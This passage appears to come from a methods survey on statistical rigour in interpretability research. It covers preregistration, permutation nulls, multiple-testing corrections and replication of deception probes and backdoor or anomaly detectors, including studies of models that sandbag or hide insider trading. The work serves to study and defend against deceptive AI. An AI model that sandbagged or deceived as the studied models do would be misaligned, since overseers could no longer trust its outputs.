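| Analysis | Outcome measure, aggregation, exclusions | Layer, pooling rule, metric, threshold |
| Reporting | Unreported models and pilot studies | Unreported layers, discarded weak backdoors |

Layers and ablation methods are not in the taxonomy, so an activation study has to add its own settings to the list.

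To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index is zero when there is no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, the index ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families, truthfully report consistent human-like anchoring in all three, and appear to have done a robustness check.

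Her registration template targets this kind of selection. A team that plans to check robustness across models or prompts lists them all beforehand and reports them all afterwards. It also discloses its pilot work and says how it will treat refused or malformed answers, which are easy to drop when inconvenient. If the team has to adapt the study as it goes, it can register a rule for doing so, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The team also attests that data collection has not started. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why not. She also suggests that funders consider making registration a condition of grants.

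### Objections and replies

Much of the best work on activations starts with someone looking at plots without a hypothesis, which nobody can plan in advance. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, value such exploratory work and want more of it. They argue that most empirical machine learning is exploratory but that researchers present it as confirmatory, partly because reviewers expect a new method to beat the old ones. They cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the data sets, the metric and the way of combining results. They recommend valuing both kinds of work but keeping them separate. Exploratory papers should be publishable as such, while confirmatory papers should follow a design fixed in advance and ideally come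 from researchers who know all the methods equally well and did not invent any of them.

Herrmann and colleagues also say that exploratory and confirmatory research lie on a continuum, and that strict confirmation is beyond machine learning for now because nobody can define the population of data sets that a result should generalise to. A team can still show where each analysis falls on the continuum. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in language models' arithmetic, gives every analysis a status. The highest is "pre-registered", which means the researchers froze the thresholds before the run. Below it are analyses that they thought of later, but for which they wrote down how they would interpret the outcome before seeing it. Exploratory analyses and pilots have their own labels.

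Registration is also hard to verify when the data already exist. The deception data sets are public and a laptop can train a probe in seconds, so a team could run every analysis, register the specification that performed best, and "confirm" it the next day. Vaccaro admits that her attestation can't prevent this, but argues that a false statement on record makes dishonesty riskier. The attestation is a weak safeguard against deliberate cheating, though most tuning is not deliberate.

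Honest teams often have some of the data already, but they can register their plans in stages. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how language models treat circular statements, fixed its behavioural tests before generating any answers. It fixed its plan for analysing the models' internals after the team had seen one model's behavioural results but before they had read any activations. The paper discloses this order, so a reader can judge which choices those results might have influenced.

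The better solution is to test on data that did not exist when the team registered. Backdoor researchers can do this easily by training new models after registering, as Kou and colleagues did with the noise pattern. Probe researchers can generate new answers. If a colleague outside the team writes the triggers or holds the labels, readers no longer have to rely only on the team's honesty.

A third objection is that preregistration does not fix a bad measure. *Preregistration of machine learning research design* (Hildebrandt, 2018) describes a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. This was true in its data because hospitals monitored asthma patients so closely that fewer of them died. A registered test on more data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the system's high accuracy. Likewise, if Kumar had registered the backdoor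 isolation score, the best possible feature would still have scored 0.40.

Registering a study's design stops researchers from switching measures. Hildebrandt uses "P-hacking", with a capital P for performance, to describe a developer who finds that a system scores 67% on one metric and 98% on another and advertises only the second. She proposes that anyone who sells a machine-learning application should have to register its research design, including later updates. A written plan also lets critics find mistakes before the money is spent. A colleague who sees "flag the top 5% of samples" next to "20% of samples contain the trigger" can point out that the method will catch at most a quarter of the triggered samples, while the plan is still easy to fix. But a registry doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the plan.

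Vaccaro argues that the low price of experiments makes registration more necessary, whereas some researchers think it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She points out that medical researchers now widely register meta-analyses, although re-analysing published studies costs almost nothing. To those who would rather rely on open code, she replies that code lets others repeat the published analysis but doesn't show what the team tried first.

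Pre-registration takes time, but it may take less with practice. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a light two-step protocol and reports that its authors, as they used registration themselves, got better at judging what to specify and in how much detail. It also notes that the difficulty depends on the study. A team competing on a standard benchmark has few choices left to fix, while a team asking whether some social outcome is predictable has many. Most probe studies are closer to the second case, because the team usually builds its own data and picks its own metric.

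### Does registration change results?

Vaccaro, summarizing other people's comparisons, writes that registered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Researchers choose whether to register, so the difference could come from the kind of team that registers or the kind of question it asks. She also describes a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. A replication follows an analysis that someone else has already fixed, so the drop is roughly what one would expect if flexible analysis had inflated the original results. But selective publication and differences between the experiments could also have contributed.

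There seems to be no such comparison for probes and backdoor detectors, only individual studies. In the IDEA paper, IDEA had the best average on its development triggers, but in the frozen test it was not the best score on either new model. In the study of unchosen states, the probe was near chance in both the development work and the registered test, and the researchers reported the failure. Neither case can show what the same team would have reported without a plan. An experiment could test this by giving several teams the same stored activations and the same question, and requiring half of them, chosen at random, to register before scoring. The organisers would then compare each team's reported AUROC with its probe's score on answers that no team had seen.

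## Comparing a result with what the same search finds by chance

A team that has already scored 32 layers on all its answers can no longer choose its settings in advance, and it may be unable to collect more answers. It can still measure how high the same search scores when there is nothing to find. This null has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best setting. If the team reports the best of 32 layers, the null is the distribution of the best score among 32 useless layers. A null for a single layer sets the threshold too low.

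### Shuffling the labels and searching again

A permutation test builds this null from the team's own data:

1. Run the search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that "deceptive" and "honest" go to random answers. Leave the activations alone.
3. Repeat everything that used the labels: train every probe, score every setting and keep the best score.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, with a new shuffle each time.
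5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose that a team tests probes for 32 layers on 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and layer 19 wins with an AUROC of 0.62. The team makes 99 shuffles. The first five might look like this, with invented scores:

| Labels | AUROC at layer 19 | Best AUROC of all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
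| Real | 0.62 | 0.62 (layer 19) |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 (layer 4) |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 (layer 27) |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 (layer 12) |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 (layer 30) |
| Shuffle 5 | 0.56 | 0.65 (layer 8) |

If layer 19 reaches 0.62 in one of the 99 shuffles, its p-value is 2/100 = 0.02, which looks significant. But if at least one layer reaches 0.62 in 33 of the shuffles, the p-value for the whole search is 34/100 = 0.34, and the team has found nothing unusual.

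Step 5 adds 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that without this, a test at the 5% level with 20 shuffles gives false positives 9.5% of the time. It can also return a p-value of zero, which no later correction can repair. In their example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if no gene matters. A search over 30,000 autoencoder features would have the same problem.

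Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, searched the activations of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. The search used 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At the best of 29 layers, the AUROC was 0.938. To estimate what the same search would find by chance, Vicidomini randomly chose which sentence in each pair counted as true, scanned all 29 layers again, and repeated this 200 times. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 across these shuffles and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. None reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

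On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the AUROC was only 0.638, but the p-value was again 0.005. With 45 pairs, an AUROC of 0.638 would not have been unusual by chance. A team therefore needs a new null distribution for each data set.

A study can run the right shuffles and still report the wrong number from them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether medical answers were correct, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. After shuffling the training labels, it reports a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers. But its table of each shuffled probe's best-layer score has a mean of 0.557 and a maximum of 0.622. If the real scores also come from the best layers, they should be compared with these best-layer scores. The real probes still score higher, but the smallest possible gap is about 0.09, compared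 with 0.22 when using the all-layer mean.

Repeating a search 1,000 times can take a lot of computation. With 25 sets of activations and five cross-validation folds, it means training 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw a benchmark during training, avoids this by using ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. A ridge probe's prediction for a held-out example is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights in that sum depend only on the activations. The team computes them once per layer and fold, and each shuffle of the labels then takes one matrix multiplication. With 1,000 examples per set and 24 layers, 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop. This method doesn't work for logistic regression, another common kind of probe, because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

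The test's p-value accounts for the search, but the reported score is not corrected for it, so the 0.81 at layer 19 in the original deception study could pass the test and still be inflated.

### What a shuffle must leave intact

A shuffle should destroy only the link between labels and activations. Suppose the 100 answers come from 20 questions with five answers each, and all five answers to a question have the same label. Shuffling the answers one by one would break up these groups and make the null distribution too narrow. The team should instead shuffle labels between questions, keeping each group of five together. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* gives a similar rule for brain scans. Successive scans of one person resemble each other, so a group study should treat people, rather than scans, as interchangeable.

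Shuffling labels sometimes doesn't remove the effect. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. For each input, an "oracle" tries all 4,960 combinations of three layers and keeps the best one. Steering works in both directions, so flipping an input's label reverses the effect without removing it, and a gap of 13 to 19 percentage points remained after shuffling.

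The study therefore used another control, giving each input the layers that the oracle had picked for a different input. Each input's own layers did better in all twelve comparisons (p ≤ 0.011), and the study concludes that the choice of layers reflects something real about each input. But if the oracle's search and the comparison use the same score, an input's own layers can't score lower, because the oracle has already found the highest score for that input. They would do better even if the effects were random numbers. A better control would score both sets of layers on data that the oracle's search had not used, such as a paraphrase of the input.

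### Max-statistic, minP and Bonferroni

Comparing the best real score with the best shuffled scores is a *max-statistic* correction, one form of the Westfall–Young method. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains why it works. A set of tests contains a false positive exactly when the largest result among the useless settings passes the threshold. If all the settings are useless and the largest result passes 5% of the time, the chance of any false positive is 5%. The team has to use the same shuffle for every layer to preserve the overlap between layers.

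The Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers needs a p-value below 0.05/32 = 0.0016. But many strongly dependent tests carry only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests, as Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) put it in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. Suppose that the 32 layers form four independent blocks of eight, and the layers in each block always score the same. Then there are really four tests, and a p-value below 0.0127 would be enough, which is about eight times the Bonferroni threshold. Meinshausen and colleagues proved that, with many tests and only a few real effects, no method that applies a single threshold to all the tests can do better than Westfall–Young, provided that the dependence stays within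 small blocks.

The choice of threshold affects which results a probe study can detect. Suppose a study tests 32 layers on 50 answers of each kind, and the correlation between the layers' errors is 0.8. If no layer carries any signal, the best one exceeds an AUROC of about 0.64 in 5% of such studies. The Bonferroni threshold, which ignores the correlation, is about 0.67. A single layer with a true AUROC of 0.70 would pass the 0.64 threshold about 87% of the time and the 0.67 threshold about 71% of the time.

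A max-statistic test on raw scores can miss real effects when some settings are noisier than others. Suppose useless probes average 0.50 at two layers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 at layer 5 and 0.08 at layer 30. A score of 0.62 at layer 5 is four standard deviations above chance. But useless probes at layer 30 reach 0.62 about 7% of the time, so the test would miss the real effect at layer 5.

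*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) measured angles between directions in the activations and found that the width of the null distribution varied from layer to layer. It was widest where the activations varied along only a few directions. The width grew with depth in most of the models but shrank in one.

The *minP* correction avoids this by giving each setting its own null. It starts from a table with one row for the real labels and one for each shuffle, and one column for each setting:

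1. In each column, replace every score with a p-value, the share of rows whose score is at least as high.
2. In each row, find the smallest p-value.
3. The adjusted p-value is the share of rows whose smallest p-value is no larger than that of the real row.

Comparing the smallest p-value across layers needs more shuffles than comparing the largest statistic. With 32 layers and 99 shuffles, a different run could rank first at each layer, so up to 32 of the 100 runs (the real one and the 99 shuffles) can tie for the smallest p-value. A real result that beats every shuffle at one layer could then have an adjusted p-value as high as 0.32. With 9,999 shuffles, it would be at most 0.0032.

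### Testing minP on 48 specifications

Mandl and colleagues proposed minP as a remedy for researcher degrees of freedom in their study of oxygen levels during surgery. Each of their 48 specifications produced a p-value from an ordinary test, so they needed permutations only to get the distribution of the smallest p-value. They tested the corrections on data sets with coin-flip outcomes, 1,000 at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 3,000 patients. An uncorrected search usually found a significant result, while minP with 1,000 permutations kept the false positive rate at about 5% for every sample size. Bonferroni kept it below 5%, so it was stricter than necessary.

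They then analysed the real outcomes, where they expected a strong effect, in random subsets of 50 to 500 patients. On average, more specifications were significant with minP than with Bonferroni at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels. This is only indirect evidence of greater power, since nobody knows the true effect in those data.

The same comparison can undermine a published claim. Mathews and colleagues tested many foods and reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to conceive boys, with a p-value of 0.0034. Young and colleagues shuffled the babies' sexes, repeated all the tests and found that the smallest p-value was 0.0034 or lower in about 28% of the shuffles.

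Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test for a specification curve also reruns every specification on shuffled data, but it can compare the median effect, rather than the best result, with its null distribution. Mandl and colleagues object that a median can hide a real effect. If 99 analyses are unsuitable and one is good, the median effect is zero, and only minP would detect the real effect. But a significant minP result may come from a single specification, so it is weak evidence that a finding is robust. A team therefore needs the median test to support a claim of robustness, and minP if it reports its best specification.

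Mandl and colleagues also describe cases where simple shuffling fails. If an analysis controls for a patient's age, shuffling either the exposure or the outcome also breaks that variable's link with age, which removes more than the effect in question. The correction covers only the specifications that researchers remember trying, so Mandl and colleagues suggest listing them in a registration before seeing any result.

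Leaving some of a search's choices out of the chance comparison can change the p-value considerably. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) scored 192 attention heads in Gemma 4 31B on how strongly they attend to matching words in English text. It also switched off heads in the same layers one at a time to see which mattered most for tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four important heads were also among the top 38 for English. The probability that four random heads would all be in the top 38 is 0.0013. Allowing for three possible scores and three possible cutoffs raised the p-value tenfold to 0.0133, which is still significant.

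That search leaves out the choice to count four heads instead of five. Taking the two most important heads for each task gives five different heads, and the fifth ranked 114th for English. Bektursun gives a probability of 0.006 that at least four of five heads would be in the top 38 by chance. With the widest cutoff, the top 50, and three independent scores, the probability would be about 0.05, so counting the fifth head makes a clear result borderline.

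### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many voxels without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of artefact in studies of neural networks. It reports analyses of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers, so that the network had learned nothing.

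The study gave the random network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then correlated the principal components of each layer with whether the review was positive. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for several combinations of layer and component, as if some of the random network's layers represented sentiment. A probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

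The correlations are luck from testing many combinations, and according to the study, they probably wouldn't survive a correction. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so the average of those lists keeps some information about which words are in the sentence, and a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal that the network is random, because the activations do contain this information. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

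The study therefore proposes a test against random networks. The p-value formula is the same, but each null result comes from running the whole method on a new network with random weights. The test was run with 100 random networks on three probing tasks.

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
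| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | About 100 standard deviations better at the input embeddings | About 25 standard deviations better in the final layers |

For the places, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did somewhat better. Pythia therefore learns something about geography after the embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests. The 25 standard deviations also make the gain sound larger than it is, because they are measured against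 the spread between random networks. That spread is probably small, so even a modest gain in accuracy would be many standard deviations.

A layer may still contain the relevant information when a probe trained on it beats guessing but does no better than a probe trained on a random network. Random layers preserve much of the information in the embeddings that a probe needs to identify parts of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own results, and adds that a task whose answer can't be read from the tokens would be a useful contrast.

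### Choosing the null

Each null keeps some parts of a study and randomises others, so a result can beat one null and fail another.

| Null | What it randomises | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between labels and activations | Would this search score as high if the activations contained nothing about the labels? |
| Random directions | The direction that a study removes or adds | Does this direction matter more than others? |
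| Random components | The heads or edges that a study selects | Did the selection find anything that a random choice would miss? |
| Random weights | What the network learned | Did training create this structure, or was it already in the input? |
| Clean models | Ordinary differences between training runs | Is this model's score unusual for a model without a backdoor? |

Vicidomini found that, after the best layer, one part of each block of the network made truth harder to read. Removing the component of that part's output along the truth direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing the component along a random direction changed nothing. This control is weak because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for very little of what the network computes. A stricter control would use random directions along which the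 activations vary as much as they do along the truth direction.

Random components can also be too weak a baseline, as Mahale's random circuits were until they matched the discovered circuits in size. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the attention heads that matter most when a model lies with those that matter most when it agrees with a user's mistake. In the smallest Gemma model, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, when chance would give about one. But two unrelated lists would also overlap if the important heads for any task cluster in certain layers. The study therefore shuffled heads only within their own layers, keeping the number of important heads in each layer the same. The overlap remained significant in all eight models it tested this way, with p-values below 0.0001.

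### Five clean models

Backdoor studies often have few clean models because training each one takes time. If a team scores one suspect model and five clean ones, and the suspect scores highest, the p-value is (1 + 0)/(5 + 1) = 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the smallest p-value possible with five clean models, however high the suspect scores.

| Clean models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
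| 10 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.050 |
| 99 | 0.010 |

Some detectors seem to avoid this by reporting how many standard deviations a suspect model's score is above the average for clean models. That requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution, and the standard deviation is uncertain. If clean scores follow a normal distribution and the team knows its exact mean and standard deviation, a score three standard deviations above the mean has a p-value of about 0.001. If the team estimates both from five clean models, the p-value is about 0.026. This still assumes a normal distribution, which five models can't confirm.

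Comparing two groups of models gives a finer null distribution. If a detector ranks five backdoored models above five clean ones, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten to call backdoored, and only one gives a perfect ranking, so the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is evidence that the detector can separate these two groups, but the threshold for judging an eleventh model would still be based on five clean scores.

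Researchers can also correct for a search by shuffling model labels. To find the threshold that the best of Berta and colleagues' 100 specifications should beat, they would randomly label 14 of the 28 models "backdoored", run all 100 specifications, keep the highest J, and repeat this a few thousand times. Each run must also use the new labels to pick the clean models for comparison. If the distances between the models' outputs have been stored, no model needs retraining.

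### What beating chance leaves open

A label shuffle breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including flaws in the data. A probe that detects answer length instead of deception would therefore pass the test easily. The medical study concludes from its shuffled labels that its probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure". The shuffles show that the probe learned something related to correctness, but this could be any feature that differs between the correct and incorrect answers.

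With enough data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. On 5,000 deceptive and 5,000 honest answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.006. A single probe chosen in advance would be significantly better than chance with an AUROC of 0.52, but useless as a detector.

A large effect can also be real but specific to one kind of data. Vicidomini fitted the truth direction to affirmative statements, at a layer also chosen on affirmative data. The AUROC was 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet", where the direction usually ranked false statements above true ones. Shuffling the affirmative statements would not have revealed this, however many times it was done. Vicidomini tested negated statements because Bürger and colleagues had already found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on them.

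## When a result fails on new data: tuning or a narrow effect

Vicidomini's truth direction worked on new affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. Someone who had tested it only on negated statements might well have wrongly blamed tuning. A score produced by tuning is too high and has to be measured again, but if the effect is real and narrow, the score can be kept and only the claim has to be narrowed.

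### Three checks, in order

1. Recompute the published number from the team's own scores and labels, or from their code if they didn't release the scores. A mismatch points to a bug, a slip in a table or another version of the data. A match shows only that the team did the sums right, since anyone can recompute the best of 32 scores as exactly as any other score.
2. Rescore the frozen method on fresh data of the same kind, such as new answers from the same model to the same sort of question. The replicator may not refit the weights, move the threshold or try another layer.
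3. Change one thing at a time: the data set, then the model, then the training recipe, going back to the original set-up before each change.

It also helps to train and test a detector from scratch in each new condition. If the new detector scores near chance too, there may be nothing to detect. If it scores well and the frozen detector doesn't, the new condition contains a usable signal that the frozen detector misses. Natarajan and colleagues did this for their ten data sets. Probes trained on 80% of a data set and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while the older probe, which was not trained on these data, scored as low as 0.374.

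Only the second check can directly expose a layer that was picked by luck, but it is less sensitive than it looks. If a replicator tests layer 19, which originally scored 0.81, on 100 new deceptive and 100 new honest answers, the original and new scores each have a standard error of about 0.031 near an AUROC of 0.80. The standard error of their difference is 0.044, so a drop of 0.09 could be noise. Choosing the best of 32 equally good layers would have inflated the original score by about 0.08, which is within that range. Collecting more new answers doesn't reduce the noise in the original score, so with 1,000 of each kind, the standard error of the difference is still 0.033.

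The replicator can learn more from the same answers by also scoring the layers that the team rejected. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Test | Layer 19 | Average of the other 31 layers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.70 | |
| Fresh answers, outcome A | 0.71 | 0.70 | Layer 19 was lucky |
| Fresh answers, outcome B | 0.74 | 0.63 | The fresh answers are harder |
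| Fresh answers, outcome C | 0.80 | 0.70 | Layer 19 really is better |

Outcome B resembles what Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet, where accuracy fell on the new images but the models' ranking hardly changed.

### Reading the pattern

| What the replicator finds | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The recomputed number differs from the published one | An error in the code or the paper | Randomness in training, if the replicator had to rerun everything |
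| The chosen setting drops on fresh data of the same kind, but the rejected ones don't | Tuning | An unlucky fresh sample |
| Every setting drops on fresh data of the same kind | Harder fresh data | Overlap between the original training and test data |
| The score holds on fresh data but drops when one condition changes | A narrow but real effect | A setting fitted to the first condition, or nothing to detect in the new one |
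| The AUROC is far below 0.5 | A confound | A sign that the team chose after seeing results, or swapped labels |
| The AUROC holds but the false positive rate climbs | A threshold that fits one condition | Too few clean cases behind the original threshold |

Khilar's false alarms on clean models with a lower learning rate belong in the last row ("Choosing settings on separate data and deciding what to hold out").

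A reversed ranking points to a confound. A detector that picks up nothing scores about 0.5, so one that scores 0.2 must still be picking up something, which was correlated with deceptive answers in the old data but is correlated with honest answers in the new data. Answer length would have this effect if deceptive answers were longer than honest ones in one data set and shorter in the other.

The rows overlap, and one study can have all three problems. A team can tune its settings to a data set itself as well as to the noise in it, and fresh data of the same kind will not expose tuning to the data set. In the earlier example of 20 settings, the winning setting lost 0.056 on a different data set even when the team had unlimited test cases. A replicator would see the score hold on fresh data of the same kind and drop elsewhere, as it would for a narrow effect. To tell the two apart, the replicator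 needs to know what the team tried and on which data. Confounds can also look like narrow effects, because the AUROC falls to 0.5 instead of reversing if the new data lack the shortcut.

### Anomaly detectors that failed on a second model

EleutherAI trains "quirky" language models to answer questions as well as they can when the prompt names Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it names Bob. An anomaly detector learns what a model's activations look like on easy questions from Alice, then has to flag Bob's questions in a mix of hard questions from both. It never sees a labelled example of Bob, just as an overseer might have no example of the misbehaviour that matters.

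In December 2023 the team reported an average AUROC of 0.95 across its data sets, and close to 0.99 where the models had become strongly quirky. The team then noticed that a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the word "Alice" was in the prompt. They made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and kept the names in the detector's training data out of the test. The original method did significantly worse. Because the team changed only one feature of the data, chosen as a likely confound, we can conclude that the old score came partly from the names.

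The team then looked for better detectors on models built from Mistral 7B, with the varied names. The best of 19 published combinations of features and scoring rules that score each input as it arrives averaged 0.87. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average and gives more weight to directions in which trusted activations barely vary. The best of seven published combinations that may also use the unlabelled test inputs as a batch averaged 0.94. The team had kept models built from Llama 3.1 8B out of this search, to use for validation.

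EleutherAI found that on Llama the detectors did about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC on each kind of task, from Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks, averaged | 0.90 | 0.92 | Yes |
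| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

All seven detectors that ran on both models scored lower on Llama than on Mistral, with average drops between 0.075 and 0.194. Picking the best detector on Mistral can't explain much of this, because it would have led to a drop only for the chosen detector. The team may still have made other choices that suit Mistral, such as the range of features to try, which would hurt every detector on Llama in the same way.

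Part of the drop occurred because Llama never learned to treat Bob differently on three of the tasks, so the detectors had nothing to find. The clearest evidence of a narrow effect is the population task, where Llama did learn the quirk and the best detector's score still fell from 0.987 to 0.581. That task is flawed, however, because nearly all the correct answers are "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The detectors worked on Mistral despite this flaw, so it can't fully explain why they failed on Llama.

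The team's own explanation is about how far apart the two kinds of activations are. For each layer they computed

separation = (distance between the centres of the Alice and Bob clusters)² / total variance of the activations

If the total variance is 100, centres 1 unit apart give a separation of 0.01, and centres 4 units apart give 0.16. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's clusters were closer together than Mistral's.

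Poor separation between the Alice and Bob clusters accounts for the failures well but explains less than it seems to, because a detector that measures distance from the Alice cluster will naturally struggle if Bob's cluster is almost in the same place. Most of the alternative detectors didn't help because they made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector and 0.99 with those of a detector based on sparse autoencoder features. Computing the separation also requires knowing which inputs are Bob's, so nobody could use it to predict whether a detector will work on a new model. The team tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that needs no labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

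Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but EleutherAI still considered it unambiguously quirky. The team concluded that a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, though they think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low. Two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models become more capable.

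### Deception probes on smaller models

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It trained its main probe on simple factual statements, which the model repeated under an instruction to be honest or dishonest. It then tested the probe on quite different material, such as cases where a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The reported scores therefore already measured performance on a new kind of data.

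In a 2026 re-analysis, a researcher first recomputed nine published AUROCs from the scores that Apollo had released, and all nine matched exactly. The researcher then trained new probes on five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo data sets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested on the other two. On held-out answers from the training data set, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The average over the 30 tests on a different data set was 0.468.

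That average combines two different results. The five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging all scored below 0.28. This reversal led to the experiment with a frozen pooling rule ("Fixing the analysis before seeing the result"). The other 25 tests average 0.52, about chance. By the table above, the reversal suggests a confound, and the near-chance scores suggest that the probes detect something specific to one data set. Format is one candidate, and the pooling-rule experiment supported a role for it. Another warning sign is that probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on every model, even the smallest. A model with one billion parameters is unlikely to have such a clear internal signal of deception, particularly in text that it didn't write.

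This experiment changed the model and the probe's training data. It also changed the match between model and text, because the small models read only answers written by the 70-billion-parameter model. It therefore neither replicates Apollo's detector nor shows that Apollo tuned anything. Apollo's probe would not fit the smaller models, whose activation vectors are shorter. The result does show that this recipe for training probes gives data-set-specific detectors on these five models. Testing for tuning would require running Apollo's frozen probe on the original model with new answers to the same scenarios.

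The researcher had also set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 on held-out role-play answers in advance, to check that the code extracted activations properly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.9365. The researcher disclosed the miss but continued, arguing that the steady rise in scores with model size suggested the code worked. Continuing on that basis seems fair for a software check, but it would not be for a claim about a detector.

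Natarajan and colleagues came closer to changing only the model. They rebuilt Apollo's instruction-based probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on answers Gemma had written. The probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, where Apollo had reported over 0.96. Changing the model also changed the answers and the layer.

### Was it the layer?

Apollo's main probe read layer 22 of 80. The re-analysis used the same relative depth in every small model, but the best layer in those models might be elsewhere. How Apollo chose layer 22 also matters.

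*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo chose the layer with the highest score on a role-play data set. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found a reason a team might do this. Choosing by held-out factual statements would have led them to layer 4, so they also used role-play answers for this probe and got layer 22. If Apollo did choose its layer this way, its role-play score is a development result. The choice of layer can't have inflated the scores on insider trading and sandbagging, because those data weren't used to make it.

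In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a paper accepted at an ACL 2026 workshop, Kumar (2026) tested whether probes transfer poorly because they are trained at the wrong layer. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 and three kinds of deceptive answer. Every probe scored at least 0.98 within a data set, but scores across data sets ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. For the two larger models, Kumar then retrained each probe at the layer that was best for the target data. The average score across data sets fell from 0.711 to 0.663 on one model and from 0.602 to 0.574 on the other.

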